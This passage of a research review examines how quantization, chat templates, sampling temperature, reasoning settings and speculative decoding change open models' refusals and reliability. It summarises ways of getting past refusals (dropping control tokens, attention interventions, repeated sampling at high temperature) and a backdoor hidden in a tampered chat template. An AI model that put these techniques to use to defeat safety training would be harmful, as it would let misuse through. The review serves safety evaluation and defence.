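Quantization does not always bring back text that a model was trained to forget. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, used the same benchmark and several of the same methods, but with their own settings. Most of their ordinary unlearned models recited no more at 4 bits than at full precision, although several had forgotten little to begin with. They also tried unlearning through adapters, which are small added matrices that take larger updates while the original weights stay fixed. At 4 bits, the best of these models could recite almost nothing from the novels and answer no questions about them, and it scored 50.3 on related material. On the news articles, the same approach barely worked at any precision. *Fast Unlearning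 at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept recall low at 4 bits on both the novels and the news.

Adapters do not always prevent quantization from restoring removed knowledge. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After gradient ascent, the model answered 2.8% of the questions it was meant to forget, but this rose to 26.2% when they simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters. Their own method held the figure at 4.4%, but accuracy on everything else fell from about 52% to 4.5%. When they merged the adapters into the model and quantized the result to 4 bits, the forgotten answers did not return. Whether the answers return therefore depends on how an operator stores and quantizes the update, as well as on how the developer made it.

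These experiments removed news, novels and facts about invented authors from small models, so they don't establish how easily knowledge of weapons, for example, would return in a large one. Rounding also doesn't erase all fine-tuning, since most 4-bit builds keep most of their refusals. But a developer who relies on unlearning can't assume that test results at full precision also apply to quantized copies.

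### Invented steps and broken commands

The clearest evidence on agents comes mainly from kinds of compression other than quantization. Low-rank compression replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones, which keeps its strongest patterns and discards the rest. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero.

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, compared low-rank compression and pruning with quantization in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model two written procedures, each with ten steps and a conditional eleventh, asked it to list the steps of one, and counted the listed steps that did not belong to that procedure. A common rule of thumb accepts a compressed build if its perplexity is at most 1.15 times the original's. A low-rank build of Mistral-7B passed, at 1.07 times, but added 1.73 wrong steps per request compared with the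 original. A pruned build failed, at 1.18 times, but added none.

Low-rank compression also added more wrong steps than pruning in Llama-3.1-8B, but only once perplexity was well above the limit. At about 1.29 times the original perplexity, low-rank compression added 1.29 wrong steps per request and pruning added 0.07. In Qwen3-8B, low-rank compression added 0.21 wrong steps per request at 1.17 times the original perplexity, just outside the limit. So only Mistral-7B clearly shows a build that passes the perplexity check but fails the procedure test.

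Quantization did better than low-rank compression. A moderately quantized build passed even though its perplexity had risen more than that of a failing low-rank build. More severe quantization failed, but by only 0.10 steps per request. Kennedy and Kennedy argue that errors cause trouble when they are large and concentrated in a few directions, as low-rank errors tend to be. They propose checking both properties before using a model as an agent. The check correctly sorted all six builds they tried, but they had set its cutoffs on those same builds, none of which was quantized.

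The test also differs from real agent work because the models only listed steps and did not carry them out. A step copied from the other procedure counted as invented. Kennedy and Kennedy ran the models without their chat templates, which could have affected how well the models followed instructions.

A broader study suggests that compressed agents will often fail in a more mundane way. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models with random errors, two pruning methods and GPTQ. They tested 16 tasks in four answer formats and described the decline with

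c ≈ exp(−n·h)

Here c is the share of the original ability that remains, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the fragility of the task in that format. Under compression, writing an answer was typically 1.4 times as fragile as choosing one from a list. Writing the answer in JSON, a format that software can read, was 2.1 times as fragile, and using a template that required the answer twice was 6.5 times as fragile. If a compressed model keeps 90% of its ability to choose an answer from a list, these ratios imply that it keeps about 80% of its ability to answer in JSON and 50% in the double template. Multiple-choice tests may therefore miss damage that matters in open-ended use.

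Rare facts also disappeared before common ones. When the models had to call software functions, 68% of the errors caused by damage were formatting failures, and in 77% of those the model had chosen the right function and inputs. An operator might repair many such errors automatically.

The order in which tasks fail is less useful for predicting what quantization will do to a new model. Within one model, GPTQ damaged tasks in much the same order as random errors did, but the order under GPTQ hardly matched from one model to another (a median correlation of 0.095). The order also failed to hold for longer tasks such as coding and multi-step reasoning, which are closer to what agents do.

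### Deception and disobedience

More seriously, compression could change whether a model is honest or follows its operator's instructions. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this and covers models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most 4-bit builds judged simple statements about as accurately as the originals. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy, for example, went from 98.0% to 97.6% with AWQ. One exception was Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose slightly with GPTQ.

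Fu and colleagues also told the quantized models to act as dishonest assistants that always lie. Many then gave false answers, even though their activations still differed between true and false statements. Because the models were told to lie, this result does not show that quantization made them deceptive. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that quantized Qwen3 models worked out an opponent's strategy about as well as full-precision ones, but it did not test whether the models would deceive the opponent.

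None of these studies measures whether compression makes a model deceive people unprompted, sabotage its work, defy its operator or cheat on how its work is graded (reward hacking). Ferrara's theory predicts that quantization will first change behavior that training rarely reinforced, but it was developed to explain stereotypes and may not extend to deception or sabotage. Refusal tests can't substitute for measuring these behaviors directly, so the evidence gives little basis for predicting whether a stolen frontier model would remain honest and obedient after compression.

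## Chat templates and the errors that break them

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when its weights are unchanged, because its safety training depends on requests arriving in a particular format, which the chat template produces. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most templates are small programs written in Jinja2, and that the serving software runs them every time someone sends a message. Besides marking turns, a template may insert a system prompt, list the tools the model can use or switch on a reasoning mode. An error in the template rarely stops the model from replying, but the model then replies to a slightly different sequence of tokens.

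### One message before and after

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of records, each with a role and some content. A new conversation might contain one record, with the role "user" and the content "How are you?" The template turns this list into a single sequence. The table shows the result for ChatML, an OpenAI template that *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses as its example.

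| Order | Piece of the sequence | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Special token that opens a turn | b |
| 2 | The word "user" | r₁ |
| 3 | "How are you?" | m |
| 4 | Special token that closes a turn | e |
| 5 | Special token that opens a turn | b |
| 6 | The word "assistant" | r₂ |

Leaving out line breaks, and with ⊕ for joining, the prompt x is

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

The last two pieces are the assistant header, which opens a turn for the model to write. The model writes its reply, perhaps "I am doing well!", and then produces the closing token, at which point the software stops generating. In a longer conversation, the template wraps every earlier message in the same way and adds an assistant header at the end.

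Other model families use different markers. If an operator sends ChatML to a model whose vocabulary doesn't include ChatML's special tokens, the tokenizer breaks the markers into ordinary letters and punctuation.

### Requests outside the format

A base model given only the text "What is the capital of France?" might answer it or write more quiz questions, since its training text contains both patterns. Chat training then trains the model on many conversations in one fixed format, which makes good replies more likely after the assistant header. It never directly tests how the model responds to the same request without that format. Some of the training probably carries over, because requests pass through the same weights with or without the format, but only experiments can show how much.

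Jiang and colleagues ran such an experiment with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 and could change the format for five of them. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled harmful.

| Model | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (its own) |
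| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | not tested | 77.7% |

Removing the control tokens raised the rate in all five models, by 13 to 71 percentage points. A typical 4-bit build changes refusal rates by only a few points, so a missing template can weaken safety far more than quantization does.

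Without control tokens, 90.6% of Vicuna's replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but the classifier labeled only 40.4% harmful. At least half of the replies therefore had no stock refusal phrase and were not labeled harmful. Some of these may have been refusals in unusual words, and others may have continued the text, as a base model would.

The effect of using the wrong template is much less predictable than that of using none. The wrong template hardly affected Llama-3, and it made Mistral safer. The share of Mistral's replies with a stock refusal phrase also rose, from 76.0% to 87.1% with ChatML and 89.2% with Vicuna's template, so the model wasn't just writing nonsense. Another model's template still presents the text as an exchange between a user and an assistant, which may be enough to keep some models safe. But for GPT-3.5, Vicuna's template was as harmful as having no control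 tokens.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that a mismatch between the training and test templates can help preserve safety. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model with one template and tested it with another. Fine-tuning weakened safety whichever template they used, though generally less with chat-style templates than with plain-text ones. In many cases, they could limit the damage by leaving a safety prompt out of the training template and adding it at test time.

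*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that even a single space at the end of the template can get past a model's refusals. Someone who edits a template by hand could easily add one by accident.

The other three models in the *ChatBug* study were Gemini and two versions of Claude. Their companies apply the template on their own servers, so outside users could not remove it. The researchers could still supply the opening of a reply, and this raised the rate of harmful replies in all eight models, as expected from the work on early tokens. Anyone who runs a model from its weights controls the whole sequence and can remove the template.

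Developers could try to make refusals work in any format. Jiang and colleagues tested adversarial training, which adds examples of the altered formats to the model's training data. This greatly reduced the problem but also made the model significantly worse at ordinary tasks.

### Why the closing tokens matter

A few fixed tokens can have this much influence because of their position. A token can't attend to later ones, so only the markers after the user's message can carry information about it. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call these closing tokens the template region and argue that models rely on it too heavily when deciding whether to refuse.

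They compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which read earlier tokens in parallel. For each head, the researchers added up the attention that the last token of the prompt paid to a region R, and took the difference:

δ_R = α_R(harmful) − α_R(harmless)

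Here α_R is the average attention to the region, so a positive δ_R means the head attends to the region more when the request is harmful. Many more heads shifted strongly toward the template region than away from it, while the reverse was true for the user's instruction. In one head of Llama-3-8B, most of the attention went to the word "tea" in a harmless request but moved to the word "assistant" in the header for a harmful one.

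A head can attend to a token without the decision depending on it, so Leong and colleagues also intervened directly. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the attention values at certain positions with values from a harmless request and measured how far the activations at the end of the prompt moved toward compliance. Replacing the values in the template region had a large effect, even when they changed only a few heads. In most of the models, the effect was much smaller at the user's own words, however many heads they changed.

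They then kept the replacement in place while the models wrote full replies to HarmBench requests. The models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often, even though the requests were not reworded. The two Llama-3 models resisted some of those jailbreaks well but did not resist this intervention, so their apparent robustness may depend on the template region.

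These results show where the models make the decision, but they don't prove that the exact template tokens are necessary. The template region comes last, so it would probably hold a summary of the request whichever tokens it contained. Overwriting that summary removes the model's assessment of the request. If the prompt ended differently, a model might form the same summary at other tokens, which could explain why foreign templates affected Llama-3 so little.

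Zhang and colleagues compare tokens more directly in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They took conversations with harmful and harmless replies, cut the replies off at 25-token intervals and inserted a new assistant header at each cut. They trained a linear classifier on the activations at the header to distinguish the two kinds of conversation. It was over 99.5% accurate across model families that included Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Classifiers that used the last token of the reply instead were consistently worse.

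In Llama-3.1-8B, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal, and every header token the researchers tried was far more informative than a plain line break. They therefore call the header tokens "safety tokens".

Inserting the header also changes how often models refuse. Given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue in less than 25% of cases. With a new header after the supplied text, it refused in more than 95% of cases, even when that text was 500 tokens long. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defense that pauses a reply every 100 tokens or so, inserts a header, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the software shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the original reply.

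The signal at the header does not guarantee a refusal. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often failed to refuse after a new header, although the classifier still detected the harm almost every time. Part of the header's effect may also come from its position, since it begins a new turn and safety training concentrates refusals there. A prompt with no assistant header lacks both the header tokens and the start of a new turn.

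### How Kimi K2 lost its tool calls

Operators can also drop the header by accident. The best-documented case involves Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is often used as an agent. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format for software to do something, such as running a search. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran the model in vLLM on 4,000 requests that Moonshot uses to check other companies' services.

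| Outcome | Moonshot's own service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

On the first run, vLLM returned 17% as many valid calls as the official service. Most of the missing calls did not register as calls because the requests ended as ordinary text. The developer traced the problem to three faults.

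The most damaging error removed the assistant header. Kimi's template adds the header only when the serving software switches on an option called add_generation_prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the options that a template function explicitly declares. Kimi's function accepted add_generation_prompt through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying as the assistant.

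The developer found this fault by building the prompt separately and sending the finished text to the model, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the option in the model's settings. The developer also submitted a change to vLLM that would let standard options through even when a function doesn't declare them.

Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that only calls a tool has no text, so its content is an empty string. vLLM converts content into a common internal format, which in this case is a list containing one empty text item. Kimi's template was written to handle only strings, so it printed the whole list into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks. In the conversation history, the model appeared to have written a fragment of code before each call. Moonshot fixed the template to handle both strings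 and lists correctly.

The third fault was in the software that reads the model's output. Kimi gives every tool call an identifier, such as "functions.search:2", but sometimes the model wrote "search:2" instead. vLLM's parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, so it discarded these otherwise valid calls. The Kimi team explained that the model tends to make this mistake when the conversation includes calls from another system, because it copies that system's style of identifier. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old identifiers before the model reads them, and the team recommends that other operators do the same. The developer also proposed a more tolerant parser. Fixing the first two faults had already made the wrong identifiers less common.

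The repairs raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 according to the final table, or 971 according to the text. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service has a component, the Enforcer, that stops the model from producing tokens naming an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Some of the reliability that Moonshot's customers saw therefore came from software around the model, which someone with only the weights would not have.

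This test measured tool use, not safety, so it doesn't show that Kimi K2 became more willing to fulfil harmful requests. The missing header makes that plausible, given what Zhang and colleagues and Leong and colleagues found at those positions. The *ChatBug* figures can't confirm it or rule it out, because that study removed every control token, while vLLM kept the markers around the user's message.

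The fault was also unusually easy to notice, because five out of six expected tool calls had disappeared and the count could be compared with Moonshot's own results. If a template error lowered refusals but left ordinary answers intact, an operator would probably have to test refusals to find it. Copies of Kimi K2 downloaded before the repair also still have the old template.

### When compression breaks the output format

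Rounding the weights can also damage formatting, because the model itself has to generate correctly formatted control tokens and tool calls. When Wang and Bagci deliberately damaged models, most of the new errors in function calls were formatting errors. Results from tests of quantized agents are more varied.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared how coding agents failed before and after quantization. With AWQ quantization, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave fewer wrong answers (59.7 per run, down from 65.0) but more invalid returns (29.0, up from 21.7). The coding model Devstral instead had fewer invalid returns but more wrong answers and timeouts. This shift was the clearest in the study and was statistically significant with both quantization methods.

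*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models that used tools in Polish, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. At 3 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model relied too heavily on particular tools. An 11-billion-parameter model did not, and the formatting errors in its tool calls fell to zero at the same precision. The third model would have passed only about half of the tasks at any precision, even if the graders had excused every formatting error.

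Quantization may mostly amplify the errors that a model already makes, which would help explain these differences. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, quantized agents made almost the same kinds of tool errors as the originals, with a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the errors were new. Gemma-4 already tended to invent tools that did not exist, and quantization made it do so more often. An operator can therefore learn a lot about a quantized agent's likely formatting errors by studying the original's.

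None of these three studies counted refusals. A bigger concern for safety research is that an evaluator may mistake a template error for an effect of quantization. A template error may have caused the losses of over 50 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, which ran in different software from the GGUF builds. In *ChatBug*, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful replies rose by 50 points when the control tokens were missing, so a formatting error could in principle cause a loss of that size by itself, though this doesn't prove that one did. An evaluator can rule out a template error by recording the token IDs that reach each build and checking that they are identical. The developer in vLLM's account of Kimi K2 recommends the same check for the subtlest template faults.

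### The template as a security risk and a safeguard

A template is text stored in its own file or inside a larger one, so someone can change it without changing the weights. Developers usually publish models at full precision, and volunteers convert them to GGUF, a format that packs the quantized weights and the template into one file. In April 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files with 3,130 different templates, according to Fogel and colleagues. Anyone who downloads such a file relies on the volunteer for both the quantization and the template.

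Fogel and colleagues showed that a tampered template can secretly add instructions to the prompt under conditions that the attacker chooses. They tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When the hidden instructions were active, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%, and the false answers were fluent and plausible. When the instructions were inactive, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of normal, so an ordinary quality test would miss the tampering. The attack worked about equally well in four serving programs, including llama.cpp and vLLM.

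Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about the altered files, because they look for malicious code and treat templates as harmless settings. The researchers informed Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared. An operator can compare the template in a downloaded file with the model developer's original. This works well for unmodified models, but it also flags the legitimate changes that many organizations make to their templates.

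The template's position in the prompt also makes it useful for protection. Fogel and colleagues combined a safety-oriented template with a safety-oriented system prompt and tested one model per family on a set of real jailbreak prompts. Together, the template and system prompt raised refusals by an average of 12.5%. The models refused none of the harmless test questions, but these came from a reading-comprehension dataset and were unlikely to cause over-refusal. Users of a hosted service can't remove such a template, but anyone with their own copy of the model can replace it by editing a few lines of text.

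## Sampling, reasoning and speculative decoding settings

An operator with the right weights and template still has three main settings to choose: how randomly the software picks tokens, how much the model reasons before answering, and whether a smaller model helps write the reply. None of these changes the weights, and most serving software offers each as a simple option.

### Temperature and repeated attempts

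At every step, the model gives each token i in the vocabulary a score zᵢ. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between probable and improbable tokens, and a high one narrows them. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

Suppose a model can begin its response to a harmful request in only two ways, one leading to refusal and the other to compliance. At temperature 1 it refuses with probability 0.95, so the odds of refusal are 19 to 1. Changing the temperature to T raises these odds to the power 1/T.

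| Temperature | Odds of refusal | Chance of refusal | Chance of complying at least once in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% | 2.7% |
| 1.0 | 19 to 1 | 95.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 to 1 | 87.7% | 73.1% |

The last column gives the chance that the model complies at least once, calculated as 1 − rⁿ, where r is the chance of refusal and n is the number of independent attempts. A model that complies with 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts. Anyone running their own copy can repeat a request as often as they like, with no company monitoring their account.

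A higher temperature doesn't always mean fewer refusals, because it moves the probability of refusing each request toward 0.5. A model that refuses a request with probability 0.05 at temperature 1 refuses it with probability 0.12 at 1.5. Increases like this can offset decreases on requests the model usually refuses, so the average refusal rate can stay nearly the same while individual decisions become much less predictable.

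Operators often combine temperature with top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9, the model in the example always refuses at temperature 1, because the refusing opening alone reaches 0.9. At temperature 1.5, the refusing opening's probability falls to 0.877, so the compliant opening stays in the set and the model sometimes complies. Real models choose among thousands of tokens, but top-p can hide a possible failure in the same way until the temperature is high enough.

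### What happens to refusals at higher temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Each request ran five times per temperature, each time with a different random seed (the number that starts the sampler's random choices). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

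Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Among runs at the same temperature, the share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, so the label changes at temperature 0 come from small numerical differences on the chip and inconsistent judging.

Many of these changes would matter little for dangerous misuse. A switch from refusal to partial help counts as a change, and requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Larsen classed 89% of these as unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The categories are rough because they come from a keyword search.

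The lowest compliance rate was 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent at that setting rather than safer. Single replies from Llama-3.1-8B were also less reliable at 1.0, which matters more in practice to an evaluator. They matched the majority of repeated replies 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0. Collecting three replies per request raised the 90.3% to about 95%.

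In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) raised the sampling temperature above 1.0 for a version of OLMo-3-7B, keeping top-p at 0.9. They used two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers were unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's own judge model separately counted how many requests OLMo fulfilled.

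| Temperature | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

Unsafe answers stayed roughly level up to temperature 1.0 and more than doubled at 1.3. The small differences at lower temperatures are probably noise, since two runs with the same greedy settings gave 3.9% and 3.0% on SORRY-Bench. But the two judges' results differ at 1.3, where SORRY-Bench's judge counted far fewer fulfilled requests. The text was incoherent by 1.6, and some replies at 1.3 may already have been too garbled to be useful.

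At temperature 1.0, replacing top-p with top-k or min-p made little difference to the unsafe rates. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The unsafe rates with these two filters were 3.0% to 4.1% on SORRY-Bench and 6.4% on AILuminate.

The effect of temperature also varies between model families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found more harmful output at 0.7 in every Llama-based model, but no clear effect in the Mistral-based ones. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into compliance, but one example is weak evidence when replies are random. Attackers don't need to know which temperature is less safe, because they can try many settings.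 One test in *Q-resafe* generated 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful.

### Temperature and quantization together

An operator who quantizes a model may also raise its temperature, for instance to reduce repetition. Prasad and Pal tested whether each change worsens the other's effects. They ran nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. This gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses, or 2,000 per configuration. A panel of six models judged the responses.

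Quantization alone did not weaken safety in seven of the nine 4-bit builds. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. AWQ is also one of the two formats that lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's audit, but the milder results here make it less likely that the format itself caused those losses.

Raising the temperature mainly made the models' decisions less stable. In the more vulnerable models, measured instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The coin-toss account predicts this if some requests move toward compliance and others toward refusal.

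The two changes mostly did not compound. Prasad and Pal calculated an index that compares the effect of making both changes with the sum of their separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means that the combined effect was smaller than the sum. One plausible reason is that rounding and random sampling both affect borderline requests most. If a higher temperature has already made a decision close to random, a rounding error can't make it much less certain.

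They conclude that 4-bit and 8-bit builds can be reasonable for models with strong safety training, and that sampling is the larger risk. That ranking depends on the threat. If a model's responses become unstable but its average attack success rate stays the same, it is about as safe as before for a user who asks once. But an attacker who can ask fifty times can exploit the instability, which the average doesn't show.

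### Turning reasoning off or down

Reasoning models also have a setting that controls how much they think before answering. Some let the operator switch reasoning off, and others offer levels of effort. In small open models, more thinking often makes answers less safe.

Latif and colleagues tested this on Qwen3, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. They sent 1,636 harmful requests to four sizes of the model and judged the final answers separately from the visible reasoning.

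| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance. SORRY-Bench's own judge measured much bigger increases on its part of the test, 14 to 22 points at every model size. The reasoning can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal, and anyone who runs the weights can read it. The increases were 5 to 13 points when unsafe reasoning was counted as well as unsafe answers.

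*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They handled jailbreak prompts poorly with reasoning on and much better with it off. The researchers then trained the models to decide, before reasoning, whether to refuse. This cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method on the 7-billion-parameter model from 59.3% to zero.

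Shortening a model's reasoning without turning it off often reduces safety. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to shorten reasoning in Qwen3-8B. Normally, the model responded safely to 68.8% of the 400 requests in HarmBench. Training it for shorter reasoning with a method called L1 lowered this to between 58% and 59%. Adding "Be concise." to the system prompt lowered it to 63.0%, or 23 fewer safe replies.

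The same short prompt slightly improved safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks in several steps, lowering the score for harmful task completion from 55.5% to 52.0%. In two smaller models, the prompt barely changed the HarmBench result, and L1 lowered it by at most 1.7 points. A model can become safer while reasoning less if its training rewards both. When Zeng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 this way, its share of safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

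These results don't give a simple rule for frontier models. In a small Qwen3 model, turning reasoning off removes a step that tends to lead the model to comply with harmful requests. But some developers train models to use their reasoning for safety. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, the model learns to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Turning reasoning off in such a model could remove a step its refusals depend on, though none of these studies tests this.

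The settings can also change without the user knowing, and some outside hosts have ignored the effort level that customers requested. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a change made by a developer. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The update covers the agent's quality and does not measure refusals or other safety behavior.

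A separate bug erased the model's earlier reasoning. An agent normally keeps its past reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it took each step. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the software cleared it again on every later turn of that session. The agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

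A third change, on April 16, added length limits to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the limits four days after adding them. None of the three faults involved the model's weights. An outsider who rebuilds the software around a model could easily miss such errors, since the company that built the model missed them in its own product. No one has tested whether erased reasoning also makes an agent forget its operator's restrictions.

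### Speculative decoding

A large model normally needs one full pass for every token it writes. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large target model checks in a single pass. Because the draft model is usually much less safe, one concern is that harmful text could get past this check.

The exact version of the method rules this out mathematically. Let p(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the target model gives it. The software accepts a proposed token with probability

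min(1, q(x)/p(x))

If the software rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which q(x) − p(x) is positive, with probability proportional to that difference. Overall, a token has probability min(p(x), q(x)) of being proposed by the draft model and accepted, and probability max(q(x) − p(x), 0) of being drawn as a replacement. These add up to q(x), the probability that the target model would have chosen the token on its own.

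For example, suppose the target model would open with a refusal 95% of the time and the draft model only 60% of the time. The software accepts every refusal that the draft model proposes. It accepts a compliant opening with probability 0.05/0.40, or one time in eight, so 5% of all responses open with compliance. In the remaining 35% of cases it substitutes a refusal, which brings the total refusal rate to 95%, the same as the target model's.

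Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether speculative decoding in vLLM gives the same replies as the target model alone. Across three pairs of small models, 90.66% of replies were identical. Rounding differences explain the other 267, of which only 10 received a different safety label. Refusal rates on AdvBench were the same with and without speculative decoding.

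In a tougher test, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original draft model. When it was used for speculative decoding, all 4,006 replies were still identical to those produced with the original draft model. These tests ran only at temperature 0, and for each pair of models they could miss a change of less than about 7 or 8 points.

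Some operators use relaxed versions, which accept more of the draft's tokens to gain speed. One such version adds a constant to the acceptance probability. If the constant is 0.2 in the example above, the software accepts a compliant opening with probability 0.325 instead of 0.125, and the combined system complies 13% of the time instead of 5%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six relaxed methods on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is given), coding and maths. They report the share of the target model's advantage over the draft that each method keeps:

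retention = (combined score − draft score) / (target score − draft score)

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, the six methods kept an average of 93% of the target's advantage in maths but only 78% on jailbreaks. Maths accuracy fell from 93% to about 90%, while the jailbreak success rate rose from 10.5% to about 26%. With a Llama target of the same size, jailbreak success rose from 8.5% to about 34%. These averages include very permissive settings, and the methods differ widely. MARS kept over 99% of the Qwen model's advantage on jailbreaks, but ran only 1.13 times as fast as the target alone on that test.

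The exact method did not match the target perfectly in this study either. Its jailbreak success rate with the Llama target works out at about 16%, compared with 8.5% for the target alone. Numerical differences or inconsistent judging may account for the gap, which is about 15 replies out of 200. Still, the mathematical guarantee assumes ideal arithmetic, so an operator has to test whether it holds for a particular program.

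Kadadekar also tested typical acceptance, a relaxed rule in vLLM, and found no detectable loss of safety. At temperature 0, that rule is almost the same as exact checking. Zhang and colleagues also used temperature 0, but their six methods can still accept a token that is not the target model's first choice. For example, MARS can accept the second choice if its score is close enough to that of the first.

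Jailbreak results suffer more than maths because the draft's influence falls mostly on the first few tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that the change in a test score is at most

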